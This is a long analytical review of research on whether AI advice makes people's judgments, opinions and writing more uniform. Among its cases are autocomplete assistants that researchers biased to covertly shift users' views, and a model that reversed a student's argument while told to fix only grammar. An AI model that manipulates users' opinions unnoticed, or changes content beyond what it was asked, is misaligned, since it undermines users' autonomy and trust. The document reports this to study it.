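He and colleagues interpret the penalty of 0.07 in the workshop-only group as a sign that training with AI made the students' errors more alike. The evidence for this is weak. The penalty was only one percentage point higher than in the other group, and the largest penalty that dependence could cause in a group of three also rises with accuracy, from 7.8 points at 68 per cent to 8.6 points at 71 per cent. The penalty is about four-fifths of that maximum in both groups.

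A further experiment with 240 students was inconclusive. One group trained with a reduced version of the AI that showed only the outline and the probability, then diagnosed all the scans alone. Their penalty on the last 15 scans was 0.06. For students who never had AI, the penalty was 0.05 in the paper's table of results but 0.06 in its text, so the reported difference is either 0.01 or zero.

Another group in this experiment used the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost access to it. On the last 15, these students were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for students who never had it, and their penalty was 0.03. They could not have been copying the AI by then, so they must have learned something from working with it. Their shared-error index was also lower, at 20.28 compared with 30.48, but here greater accuracy explains roughly 60 per cent of the difference.

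All these results come from beginners. Experienced radiologists may have less shared bias for an AI to correct. If so, the AI's own mistakes would matter more. The groups were also simulated, as in the study by Fügener and colleagues.

### An AI biased against the crowd

If AI helps a crowd by correcting a shared bias, the direction of the AI's bias should matter. Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa (2025) varied that direction in *Effective but untrustworthy*. They showed 512 people in Japan images of dark and light tiles representing a patient's cells. The patient had a disease if more than half the tiles were dark. Each person judged 82 images alone, then judged them again with a fictional AI's verdict beside each one, and then judged them alone once more.

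Each participant saw one of five versions of the AI, which reported disease when the share of dark tiles exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 50 per cent in the accurate version, 40 and 45 per cent in the two versions that over-diagnosed, and 55 and 60 per cent in the two that under-diagnosed. Shirasuna and colleagues estimated the share of dark tiles at which each participant switched from judging a patient healthy to judging the patient ill.

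On their own, people shared a small bias and tended to switch slightly too early, at around 47 or 48 per cent. With the AI that used a 40 per cent threshold, the average switching point moved further from the correct value, to 44.3 per cent. With the AI that used a 55 per cent threshold, it moved to 49.4 per cent, which is almost exactly right. With the accurate AI, it stayed at 48.0 per cent.

Such small shifts could change the result of a crowd vote, for example on an image with 49 per cent dark tiles. If people's switching points are scattered evenly around 48 per cent, more than half of them will wrongly report disease, whereas if they are scattered evenly around 49.4 per cent, the majority will be right. This is an inference from the averages, because Shirasuna and colleagues did not calculate group verdicts.

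They also report accuracy on difficult images, defined as those with 43 to 53 per cent dark tiles. On these, people scored 76 per cent with the accurate AI, 74 per cent with the 55 per cent threshold and 51 per cent with the 40 per cent threshold. They present the first two figures as a sign that an AI with an opposing bias can work about as well as an accurate one. But this range contains more healthy images than diseased ones, which favours an AI that leans towards "healthy". The AI with the 55 per cent threshold calls every image in the range healthy and is right at about 73 per cent of the dark-tile levels, while the one with the 40 per cent threshold calls every image diseased and is right at about 27 per cent. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the bias's direction from the effect of how often the advice was wrong. The estimated switching points are more convincing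 because they use all the images.

People considered the AI more trustworthy when its bias matched their own. If users choose between AI models in the same way, they will prefer one that reinforces an error they already share over one that would correct it.

### Advice that is nearly always wrong

In the experiments on forecasts and scans, the adviser was often helpful, so following it was usually reasonable. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) instead chose six questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. The questions were about visual details in films, such as which animal decorates the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked these questions, with or without access to the model's answers, and could decline to answer.

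When no money was at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for people with AI access. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People also admitted ignorance less often when they had AI. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent with it.

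Paying users 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. They asked for advice less often and got between 14 and 17 per cent of the questions right, still far fewer than the unaided groups. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same as when people had to ask for it.

For a crowd, it matters most whether the users all gave the same wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues recorded whether answers were right, but not how the wrong ones were distributed. Their design would also have kept errors from concentrating on one answer, because in all but the first experiment the program picked one of three prerecorded model answers at random for each person. One user might read that the pirates' ship carried a boar, another a crocodile and a third a wolf. Two people who copied their advice would have agreed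 only about a third of the time. This resembles a chatbot whose answer changes each time somebody asks, so the results don't show what would happen with one that gives everybody the same wrong answer.

Of the 18 published prerecorded answers, one was right and another was partly right, so someone who copied every answer would score between 6 and 11 per cent. In the three experiments that report accuracy with these answers, users with no money at stake scored between 7 and 10.5 per cent. Near-total copying would produce scores like these, but they don't prove that everyone copied.

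With only about 9 per cent of AI users giving the right answer, a vote would have failed even if the rest had divided evenly between three wrong answers, because each of those would have had about 30 per cent of the vote. The right answer has a much better chance of winning among people without AI. In the same three experiments, between 33 and 41 per cent of the answers they gave were right, and their mistakes came from separate guesses. They also left between 17 and 35 per cent of the questions unanswered, so a poll of them would have shown that many did not know the answer. A poll of the AI users would have shown almost no sign of this.

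The size of the loss can't be generalized to everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that the model got wrong. When they gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, although all three failed to identify the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The experiments do show that many people will accept an answer they cannot check, even when there is no penalty for admitting they don't know.

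### Why the results disagree

The AI's accuracy explains some of the disagreement between the experiments, if it is compared with the accuracy of the crowd rather than that of the average person. Groups of three students without AI were right 70 per cent of the time, so they could learn a great deal from an AI that was right 83 per cent of the time. The people in Fügener and colleagues' study had knowledge that the AI lacked, so groups without AI could reach the right answer by majority vote on questions the AI got wrong. The film experiments are the simplest case, because advice that is nearly always wrong makes individuals as well as groups less accurate.

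The same kind of AI can have opposite effects, and whether the crowd was already biased helps to explain why. The medical students shared a tendency to over-diagnose that the AI did not have, so following the AI made their errors less alike. The biased forecasting assistant overestimated everything, and on the five remaining questions the control group as a crowd already had little error. The assistant's overestimates could have helped only if the control group had been guessing too low.

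The effect of advice also depends on how much weight people give it. According to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer. At that weight, by the break-even condition for shared advice, a crowd whose errors are unrelated to the AI's improves as long as the crowd's own squared error is more than a fifth of the AI's. The film participants came close to adopting the advice outright, perhaps because they had only a vague memory to compare it with. The students could look at the scan themselves, along with the AI's measurements.

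The lung-cancer figures allow a rough estimate of how much the students gained by rejecting most of the AI's wrong answers. If they had instead accepted its answers 84 per cent of the time, whether right or wrong, each student would have been right about 73 per cent of the time instead of 81. Groups of three would have been right about 79 per cent of the time instead of 89, assuming that all the scans the AI got right were equally hard, and so were all those it got wrong. Both figures are still better than those of the students who never had the AI. The difference would grow in larger groups, because a majority vote of the actual students could have corrected most of the AI's mistakes, while a majority vote of the uncritical students would have repeated them all and been right only 83 per cent of the time, like the AI itself.

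## Studies of opinions and writing

Nobody can mark an opinion about the death penalty right or wrong, so error correlation and the dependence penalty don't apply. Researchers can still check whether people who use the same AI end up with more similar opinions. But many of the studies cited on this question examined essays and stories, and what people write with an AI's help may differ from what they think.

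### Autocomplete that takes a side

The most direct evidence about opinions comes from experiments with writing assistants that researchers biased on purpose. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The suggestions affected both what these people wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

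A team including several of the same researchers published two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they worked. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, in phrases of about 24 words that they could accept by pressing tab. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete.

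On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group's attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group's. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions cannot explain the whole shift. About 30 per cent of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. Because these people selected themselves, they are hard to compare with the unaided group. But people who rejected every argument for testing probably liked testing less than average to begin with, so the selection is more likely to have hidden an effect than created one.

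In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Attitudes shifted from the earlier answers towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not.

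Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

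The researchers chose the AI's bias and applied it to everyone who wrote about a topic, so the half-point shift is not an estimate of how an ordinary chatbot affects its users. They also measured only short-term effects. The experiments do not explain why attitudes moved. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, inferred their views from their own words, or found the AI's arguments easier to recall.

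### A shifted average and a narrower spread

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words. A shift in the average opinion does not show that people's opinions have become more alike. Suppose four people rate their support for a policy as 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and then write about it with an AI that strongly favours the policy. If each rating then rises by one point, the average rises from 2.5 to 3.5, but the ratings differ as much as before.

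| | Ratings | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the AI | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| If everyone moves up half a point | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| If everyone moves a fifth of the way to 5 | 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| If only the two most favourable people move | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 2.50 |

The average rises by half a point in all three cases, but the spread may stay the same, fall by about a third or double. Dolan and Science News report only the average shift in the autocomplete experiments, which is consistent with any of these outcomes.

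Research on biased search engines offers a comparison, with figures for both the average change in opinion and the spread of opinions. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* includes an experiment in which one group saw search results favouring the view that people are born gay, and another saw results favouring the view that they choose to be. On an 11-point scale, average opinion moved towards the favoured view by 1.02 points in the first group and 0.86 in the second. The standard deviation of opinions rose from 2.9 to 3.0 in the first group and from 3.1 to 3.6 in the second, compared with a rise from 2.9 to 3.2 in the control group. So the biased results changed people's minds without making their opinions more alike. An AI that drafts people's sentences could have a different effect, but researchers would have to measure the spread of opinions to find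 out.

The result also depends on what people thought beforehand. If 80 per cent of a population opposes a law and an AI converts a quarter of the opponents, the split becomes 60 to 40. The effective number of stances rises from 1.65 to 1.96, and a poll would show a more divided public, even though one system had caused a fifth of people to change sides. If the AI instead converts a quarter of the law's supporters, the split becomes 85 to 15 and the effective number falls to 1.53. A population's opinions can therefore become more varied and less independent at the same time. Two popular models with opposite leanings could have a similar effect, by moving their two groups of users further apart while making the users within each group more alike.

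### Essays that avoid taking a position

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, measured the distribution of stances as well as writing style. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had to write without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40 per cent of their text with the AI or had not used it at all, and the other 27 as heavy users.

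GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people without AI. That is a relative increase, so if 40 per cent of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68 per cent of the heavy users' essays would have been.

In what they call a randomized controlled trial, Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned access to the AI, but not how heavily people used it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, so heavy users might have written neutral essays anyway. The light users' essays resembled the unaided ones, which is consistent with both this explanation and the idea that AI drafting makes essays neutral. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

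Even if the AI caused the neutrality, it may not have changed the writers' opinions. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers rated theirs, but were about as satisfied. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-generated essays fail to convey what the users think.

Abdulhai and colleagues' second test does not depend on how people choose to use AI. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with comments from an expert and the student's own revision. They then gave the original drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise. When they plotted text embeddings of the drafts and revisions, the students' changes were small and went in many directions. The models' changes were larger and all went in much the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only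 the grammar.

One student's draft argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A student who missed the change would have handed in the opposite argument without changing their mind. However, the test gave nobody the chance to reject an edit, which a real writer could do.

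Abdulhai and colleagues also studied peer review, where written judgments have consequences. Detection software had classed 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. On about 9,000 papers with one such review and one written by a person, the AI-generated review's score was about one point higher on average. The AI-generated reviews also put less weight on the research's clarity and significance. Differences between papers can't explain these results, because both reviews in each pair were of the same paper, but reviewers who hand the job to an AI may be more lenient anyway. If two of a paper's four reviewers use the same model, its tendencies count twice in the average score, and whoever calculates that average may not know.

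### Stories and ideas

In a well-known 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some fiction writers story ideas from an AI. Those writers' stories were better on average than those of unaided writers, but also more similar to one another. This resembles a crowd whose average estimate gets worse as its members' estimates improve, though the comparison is limited because similar stories are not shared errors and nobody averages them.

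De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people who created something using AI with people who worked alone. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity among the AI users' work, and no sign that publication bias explained it. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI-assisted work would be higher than a random score from the unaided work about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect.

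The effect was strongest when people proposed solutions to a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker for open-ended tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip. The studies covered ideas, designs, art and creative writing, and a person can list an idea without believing in it, so the findings may not apply to political opinions. If they do, the effect might be larger there, because many political questions resemble the transport problem.

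A few of the studies also gave people a new task after they had stopped using the AI, and their work was still more alike than that of people who had never used it. This is relevant to belief because the AI did not write this later work. De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan (2026), for *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, that the evidence that this similarity persists is preliminary. They also compare homogenization to fixation, a familiar psychological effect in which seeing examples limits the ideas people have later. People who all remember the same examples may produce similar ideas for a while without having changed how they think.

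### Two large studies that seem to disagree

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 university applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. After the release, the words in the essays became more varied while the ideas became less varied, both within each essay and across essays. Raters nevertheless judged the later essays more creative because of their more varied words, even when considering many essays together.

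Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They conclude that AI makes writing styles more uniform but largely preserves meaning.

The two studies measured different things.

| | Moon and colleagues | Sourati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Variety of words in the essays: rose | Differences between texts in the complexity of the writing: fell |
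| Meaning | Variety of ideas within and between applicants' essays: fell | Similarity between each text and its own AI rewrite: stayed high |

The findings on style are compatible, because each essay can have a more varied vocabulary while the essays differ less in how varied their vocabulary is. This would happen if applicants' essays used to have between 40 and 60 different words in every 100 and now all have between 65 and 70.

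The findings on meaning are compatible too. Sourati and colleagues had three AI models rewrite texts from before ChatGPT, and 87 per cent of the rewrites had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals (1 means identical embeddings). This does not rule out convergence between authors. If two essays have a similarity of 0.81, a text whose embedding is exactly halfway between theirs has a similarity of √((1 + 0.81)/2) ≈ 0.951 to each. An AI could therefore turn both essays into the same text and still score above 0.95 on both. Real rewriting won't go that far, but a small shift in a common direction, like the one Abdulhai and colleagues observed, could easily score above 0.95. So could the edit that reversed the student's argument about self-driving cars, because embeddings can miss a negation.

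Both studies also have to separate AI's influence from other changes over the same years. In Moon and colleagues' data, the shift was strongest among minority applicants. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions, which could have changed what these applicants in particular wrote about. But in three controlled experiments by Moon and colleagues, AI use also made words more varied and ideas less varied, so AI probably accounts for at least part of the trend.

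Sourati and colleagues tracked how much Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts varied in complexity over several years. Among the abstracts, the differences in complexity had been shrinking before ChatGPT appeared and then shrank faster. Among the news articles, they fell sharply when ChatGPT was launched, but the amount of AI-written text did not reliably predict later changes. The researchers also had AI models rewrite texts, which gives better evidence of cause. Rewriting generally reduced the variance in complexity, by 21 to 50 per cent where the reduction was statistically significant. There were exceptions. For example, the variance rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the computer science abstracts.

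### Will culture resist?

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that AI is narrowing people's perspectives and reasoning as well as their language. Models learn the most common patterns in their training data, which over-represent rich, English-speaking countries, and further training on human ratings tends to make their answers more uniform. As people adopt these patterns, their writing becomes training data for later models. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati says that even people who don't use AI may feel pressure to write and think like those who do. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani accept that some standardization is useful, because too much variety makes it harder to communicate and coordinate.

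Their case is strongest on language, where they can cite text that people have produced. On perspective, they cite studies in which GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values and morals 1,000 times, and its answers varied much less than people's did. That is a reason to worry about the model, but the studies did not measure the views of people who consult it. As evidence about those people, they cite the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which used assistants with a built-in bias.

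Much of their evidence on reasoning is again about models. For example, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o four times slower to learn a classification rule with exceptions. The experiments they cite on people's own thinking are mostly about creative ideas. They also write that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals, but Hong and Page, whose 2004 paper they cite, claimed in its title only that such groups can do so.

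Other researchers expect people to resist uniformity. In the Chinese newspaper article *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, Liu (2026) reports that Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, compares AI with globalization. Acerbi says that the number of languages has fallen during globalization, but new cultures have kept appearing on a smaller scale. Liu attributes this resilience to people's wish to be distinctive, which grows stronger when they fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. Many people already avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

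This reply is more convincing for style than for conclusions. People can avoid a telltale phrase because they recognize it, but most participants in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Someone who removes the AI's characteristic words may still keep its argument. The admissions essays also suggest that being different isn't always rewarded, since the raters preferred the essays from the period when ideas had become more alike. However, political opinions are often part of people's identity, and people who want to disagree with a rival group may hold on to their views more firmly than to their phrasing. Acerbi's comparison doesn't establish how strong that tendency is when the influence is private and hard to notice.

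### From similar texts to similar beliefs

Texts can become more alike without any change in what their writers believe. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess the party of members of the US Congress from their speeches, then had AI models rewrite the speeches. The software's accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.49, and its errors leaned toward labelling Republicans as Democrats. The politicians' views had not changed, so a researcher who tracked public opinion through AI-polished text could report a shift to the left that had not occurred.

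An AI can also change people's beliefs without its words appearing in their writing. The attitudes of the autocomplete users who accepted no suggestions still shifted, and searching their essays for AI-written text would not have revealed this.

A council that uses wording to decide whether residents' letters about a new road are independent could therefore mistake 500 separate judgments for an organized campaign, or count one chatbot's judgment 500 times.

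Uniform text can still affect beliefs later, because other people read it. Applicants study successful essays, and researchers learn from reviews what their field values. If published arguments about a policy become more alike, readers will see fewer distinct arguments, even if the writers privately disagree as much as ever. The studies of writing are good evidence that the text available to readers is becoming less varied, but only indirect evidence about what people conclude.

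Direct evidence would not be hard to collect. The second autocomplete experiment measured opinions before and after the writing task, with random assignment and a control group, so researchers could use its data to calculate whether the spread of opinions changed. In the four-person example, moving everyone a fifth of the way to the AI's position cuts the standard deviation by a fifth. With 250 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Another experiment could use an ordinary chatbot without an added bias, cover many moral and political questions, and ask people for their opinions again some weeks later, without AI.

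## Shared errors of AI models and their trace in human forecasts

In most experiments on AI users, everyone in a group consulted the same model. In practice, people use different models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If these models made different mistakes, their users' errors would partly cancel out, and competition between AI companies would help keep the group's combined judgment accurate.

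### Different models, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using recorded answers to multiple-choice exam questions from more than 350 models. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60 per cent of the time. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

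People would also agree more often than these chance figures, because some wrong options are usually more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people, so their averages don't show how much of the agreement is peculiar to AI, but their results do show which models are most alike. On the first leaderboard, a typical pair of models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. In the study's regression, this figure rises to about 74 per cent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On the second leaderboard, a shared company and a shared basic design each added 7 or 8 points, and higher accuracy added 5.

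The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong does not show how often both are wrong, which matters because better models make fewer mistakes. Two weak models that are both wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and match on 60 per cent of those, give the same wrong answer on 12 per cent of all questions. For two strong models that are both wrong on 5 per cent, and match on 74 per cent of those, the figure is less than 4 per cent. Users of the strong models would share fewer errors in total, but when both models were wrong, switching between them would be less likely to reveal the error.

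A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. A Google model and a model sold by the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

In another simulation, employers used AI to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of these may have been poor candidates for any of the jobs. In a related simulation, employers hired the best people when they all used the latest models. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

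Goel and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and similarity with CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of agreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, since agreement was only slightly higher on the hardest questions.

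The trend was steeper among models that had extra training in following instructions, as all popular chatbots do. A small Falcon model and a Llama model of similar accuracy had a CAPA of 0.04 without this training and 0.17 with it. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that training after the initial stage on raw text is the main reason AI output becomes less varied. The same training also makes models more accurate and less toxic, so companies are unlikely to give it up for more variety.

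Building models differently might reduce shared errors more than Goel and colleagues expect, judging by their own figures. Most chatbots use a design called the transformer. Among instruction-trained models, a Falcon model built on an alternative design, Mamba, had a CAPA of about 0.06 with Llama and Mistral models, compared with about 0.17 for Falcon's own transformer. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model.

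More recent models still tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 70 per cent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 95 per cent of the time.

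### Many answers from one model

A thousand AI answers to a question could come from one model asked the same thing a thousand times, from several models, or from one model whose users each have their own wording and conversation history. In a study published in November 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the first two cases directly. They put 529 estimation questions to 15 models that anyone can download, and measured errors in powers of ten because the answers ranged from tiny fractions to very large numbers.

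The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models. By Kish's formula, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. Thirty answers from 30 different models would be equivalent to 1.65, and adding more models could not raise that above 1.7. In practice, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its typical error by 1.7 per cent. If the model's answers to each question had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been between 74 and 79 per cent.

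All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below about a million and underestimate those above it. This pattern explains only about 17 per cent of the error shared by a model's answers to the same question. Similar training text or misleading questions could account for much of the rest. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of it.

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 made the spread of answers more than four times as wide, but changed the error of a ten-answer average by at most about 1 per cent. Letting copies of a model read and revise one another's answers cut the spread by 93 per cent and did not change the shared error.

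A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than teams made up of only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried significantly outperformed a team made up of only the most accurate model. If chatbots differ enough in accuracy, a crowd using a mix of them could therefore do worse than a crowd using only the best one.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested models that are small by current standards and switched off extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to leading chatbots. The results of Kim and Goel give no reason to expect larger models to be more independent of one another.

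There is much less evidence on the third case, in which one model answers many users who each ask in their own way. In the estimation study, some runs used a differently worded prompt. For the six models affected, differences between runs accounted for at most 11 per cent of the variance in errors. In another test, each member of a five-model team received its own template for breaking a problem into steps. The team's error fell by 4.6 per cent, but the study tried so many changes that this could be chance. Neither test included users' earlier conversations, which could make a model's errors differ more from person to person, especially if the model tends to repeat what each user already believes.

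### What chatbots tell people compared with a web search

Wright and colleagues tried many more wordings but also left out user histories. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 prompt templates based on real requests. They compared the effective number of distinct claims in the answers with the number in the top 40 Google results for each topic.

Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the web pages did. GPT-5, the most varied model, had an effective number of 2,621, compared with at least 3,110 for the search results, so search was at least 18.7 per cent more varied than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says instead that GPT-5 is at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but the correct figure for that comparison is about 16 per cent.

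Without retrieved web pages, the effective number of distinct claims averaged 940, and letting models draw on such pages added about 650. Larger models produced fewer distinct claims than smaller ones. In three of the four model families, newer versions produced more than older ones. This improvement is compatible with the finding that mistakes are becoming more alike, because a model can make a wider range of claims about democracy while getting the same exam questions wrong as its competitors.

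The comparison probably overstates the variety people get from search, because hardly anyone reads 40 pages. If most people open only the first result, they also share a single source. Wright and colleagues did not check which claims were true, so some of the extra variety on the web may be errors. They measured what a population of users could read, but not what those users believed afterward.

### Three models and 568 forecasts

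Forecasting websites keep dated records of what people believed before and after chatbots became common. They also record what happened, so researchers can score both people and models. Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* presents three studies of shared AI error that use records from Metaculus, a site where people estimate the probability of future events.

For the first study, Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions that were settled between 2019 and 2025 and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each. A forecast's error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs, with an average of 0.77. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but leaving out 154 questions that all three models answered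 correctly and with near-certainty hardly changed the average.

Spiro puts the effective number of judges among the three models at about 1.3. The standard formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), gives about 1.2.

Spiro's published figures imply that two models' forecasts typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points, even though their errors had a correlation of 0.77. The difference can be estimated from the errors because subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. The errors still correlate strongly because both models are scored against the same outcome. In the extreme case, two forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to every question have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has a mistaken belief.

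The correlation still correctly shows how little averaging helps. The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared error. Lower is better, and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. The three models averaged 0.175. By Page's identity, a plain average of their forecasts would have scored about 0.15. The human crowd on Metaculus scored 0.084.

However, the correlation of 0.77 needs a human comparison before it can count as evidence of a common bias. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, but those crowds did not answer the same 568 questions. Individual Metaculus forecasters also face the same surprises, so their errors might correlate much more strongly than 0.1 to 0.3.

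Models can also agree because they have learned the same correct information. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models' forecasts of 104 football matches and found that combining them improved the average Brier score by only 0.0047. If the combination was a plain average, the models' probabilities typically differed from their mean by about 4 percentage points. The best model was as accurate as the bookmakers, with three-outcome Brier scores of 0.497 and 0.498 respectively. Much of the models' shared error came from the unpredictability of football.

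### Looking for AI influence in the human crowd

Spiro's second study tests whether the crowd's forecasts moved closer to the models' forecasts after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. It uses 179 questions that were open before and after the launch. For each one, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 and its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

The crowd did tend to move in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But both the crowd and the models may simply have been moving towards the truth. The crowd had received more news by February, and the models answered in 2025. Spiro therefore separated the two influences with a regression:

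change in crowd's forecast = constant + a × (outcome − old forecast) + b × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The coefficient b is the weight the crowd put on the models' forecasts, treating those forecasts as advice. The estimate was 0.023, meaning that the crowd moved 2.3 per cent of the way to the models' forecasts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

The test could easily have missed a real effect. If the true weight was 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 0.073, so it includes the effect we would see if a fifth of the forecasters had consulted an AI and moved the typical third of the way to its answer, which would have moved the crowd's average 6.7 per cent of the way. Metaculus also reports a median, which can hide a shift among a minority even better than an average does.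 Detecting a weight of 0.023 reliably would take about 1,300 questions, rather than the 500 or so that Spiro suggests, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of questions.

Spiro also found no fall in the variance of the crowd's forecasts. This variance was calculated across the 179 questions, using one crowd forecast per question, so it does not measure how much people disagreed on a single question. Forecasters could have converged on every question without changing it.

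Timing is an even bigger problem. The second forecast dates from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have been using it regularly. Forecasters couldn't have consulted any of the three models in the study, because none existed yet. The test works only if the chatbot of early 2023 leaned the same way as models released a year or more later.

In the third study, Spiro compared the average errors of the models and the crowd for each topic. A positive figure means forecasts were too high on average.

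| Topic | Questions settled before / after launch | Models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +0.17 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.08 |

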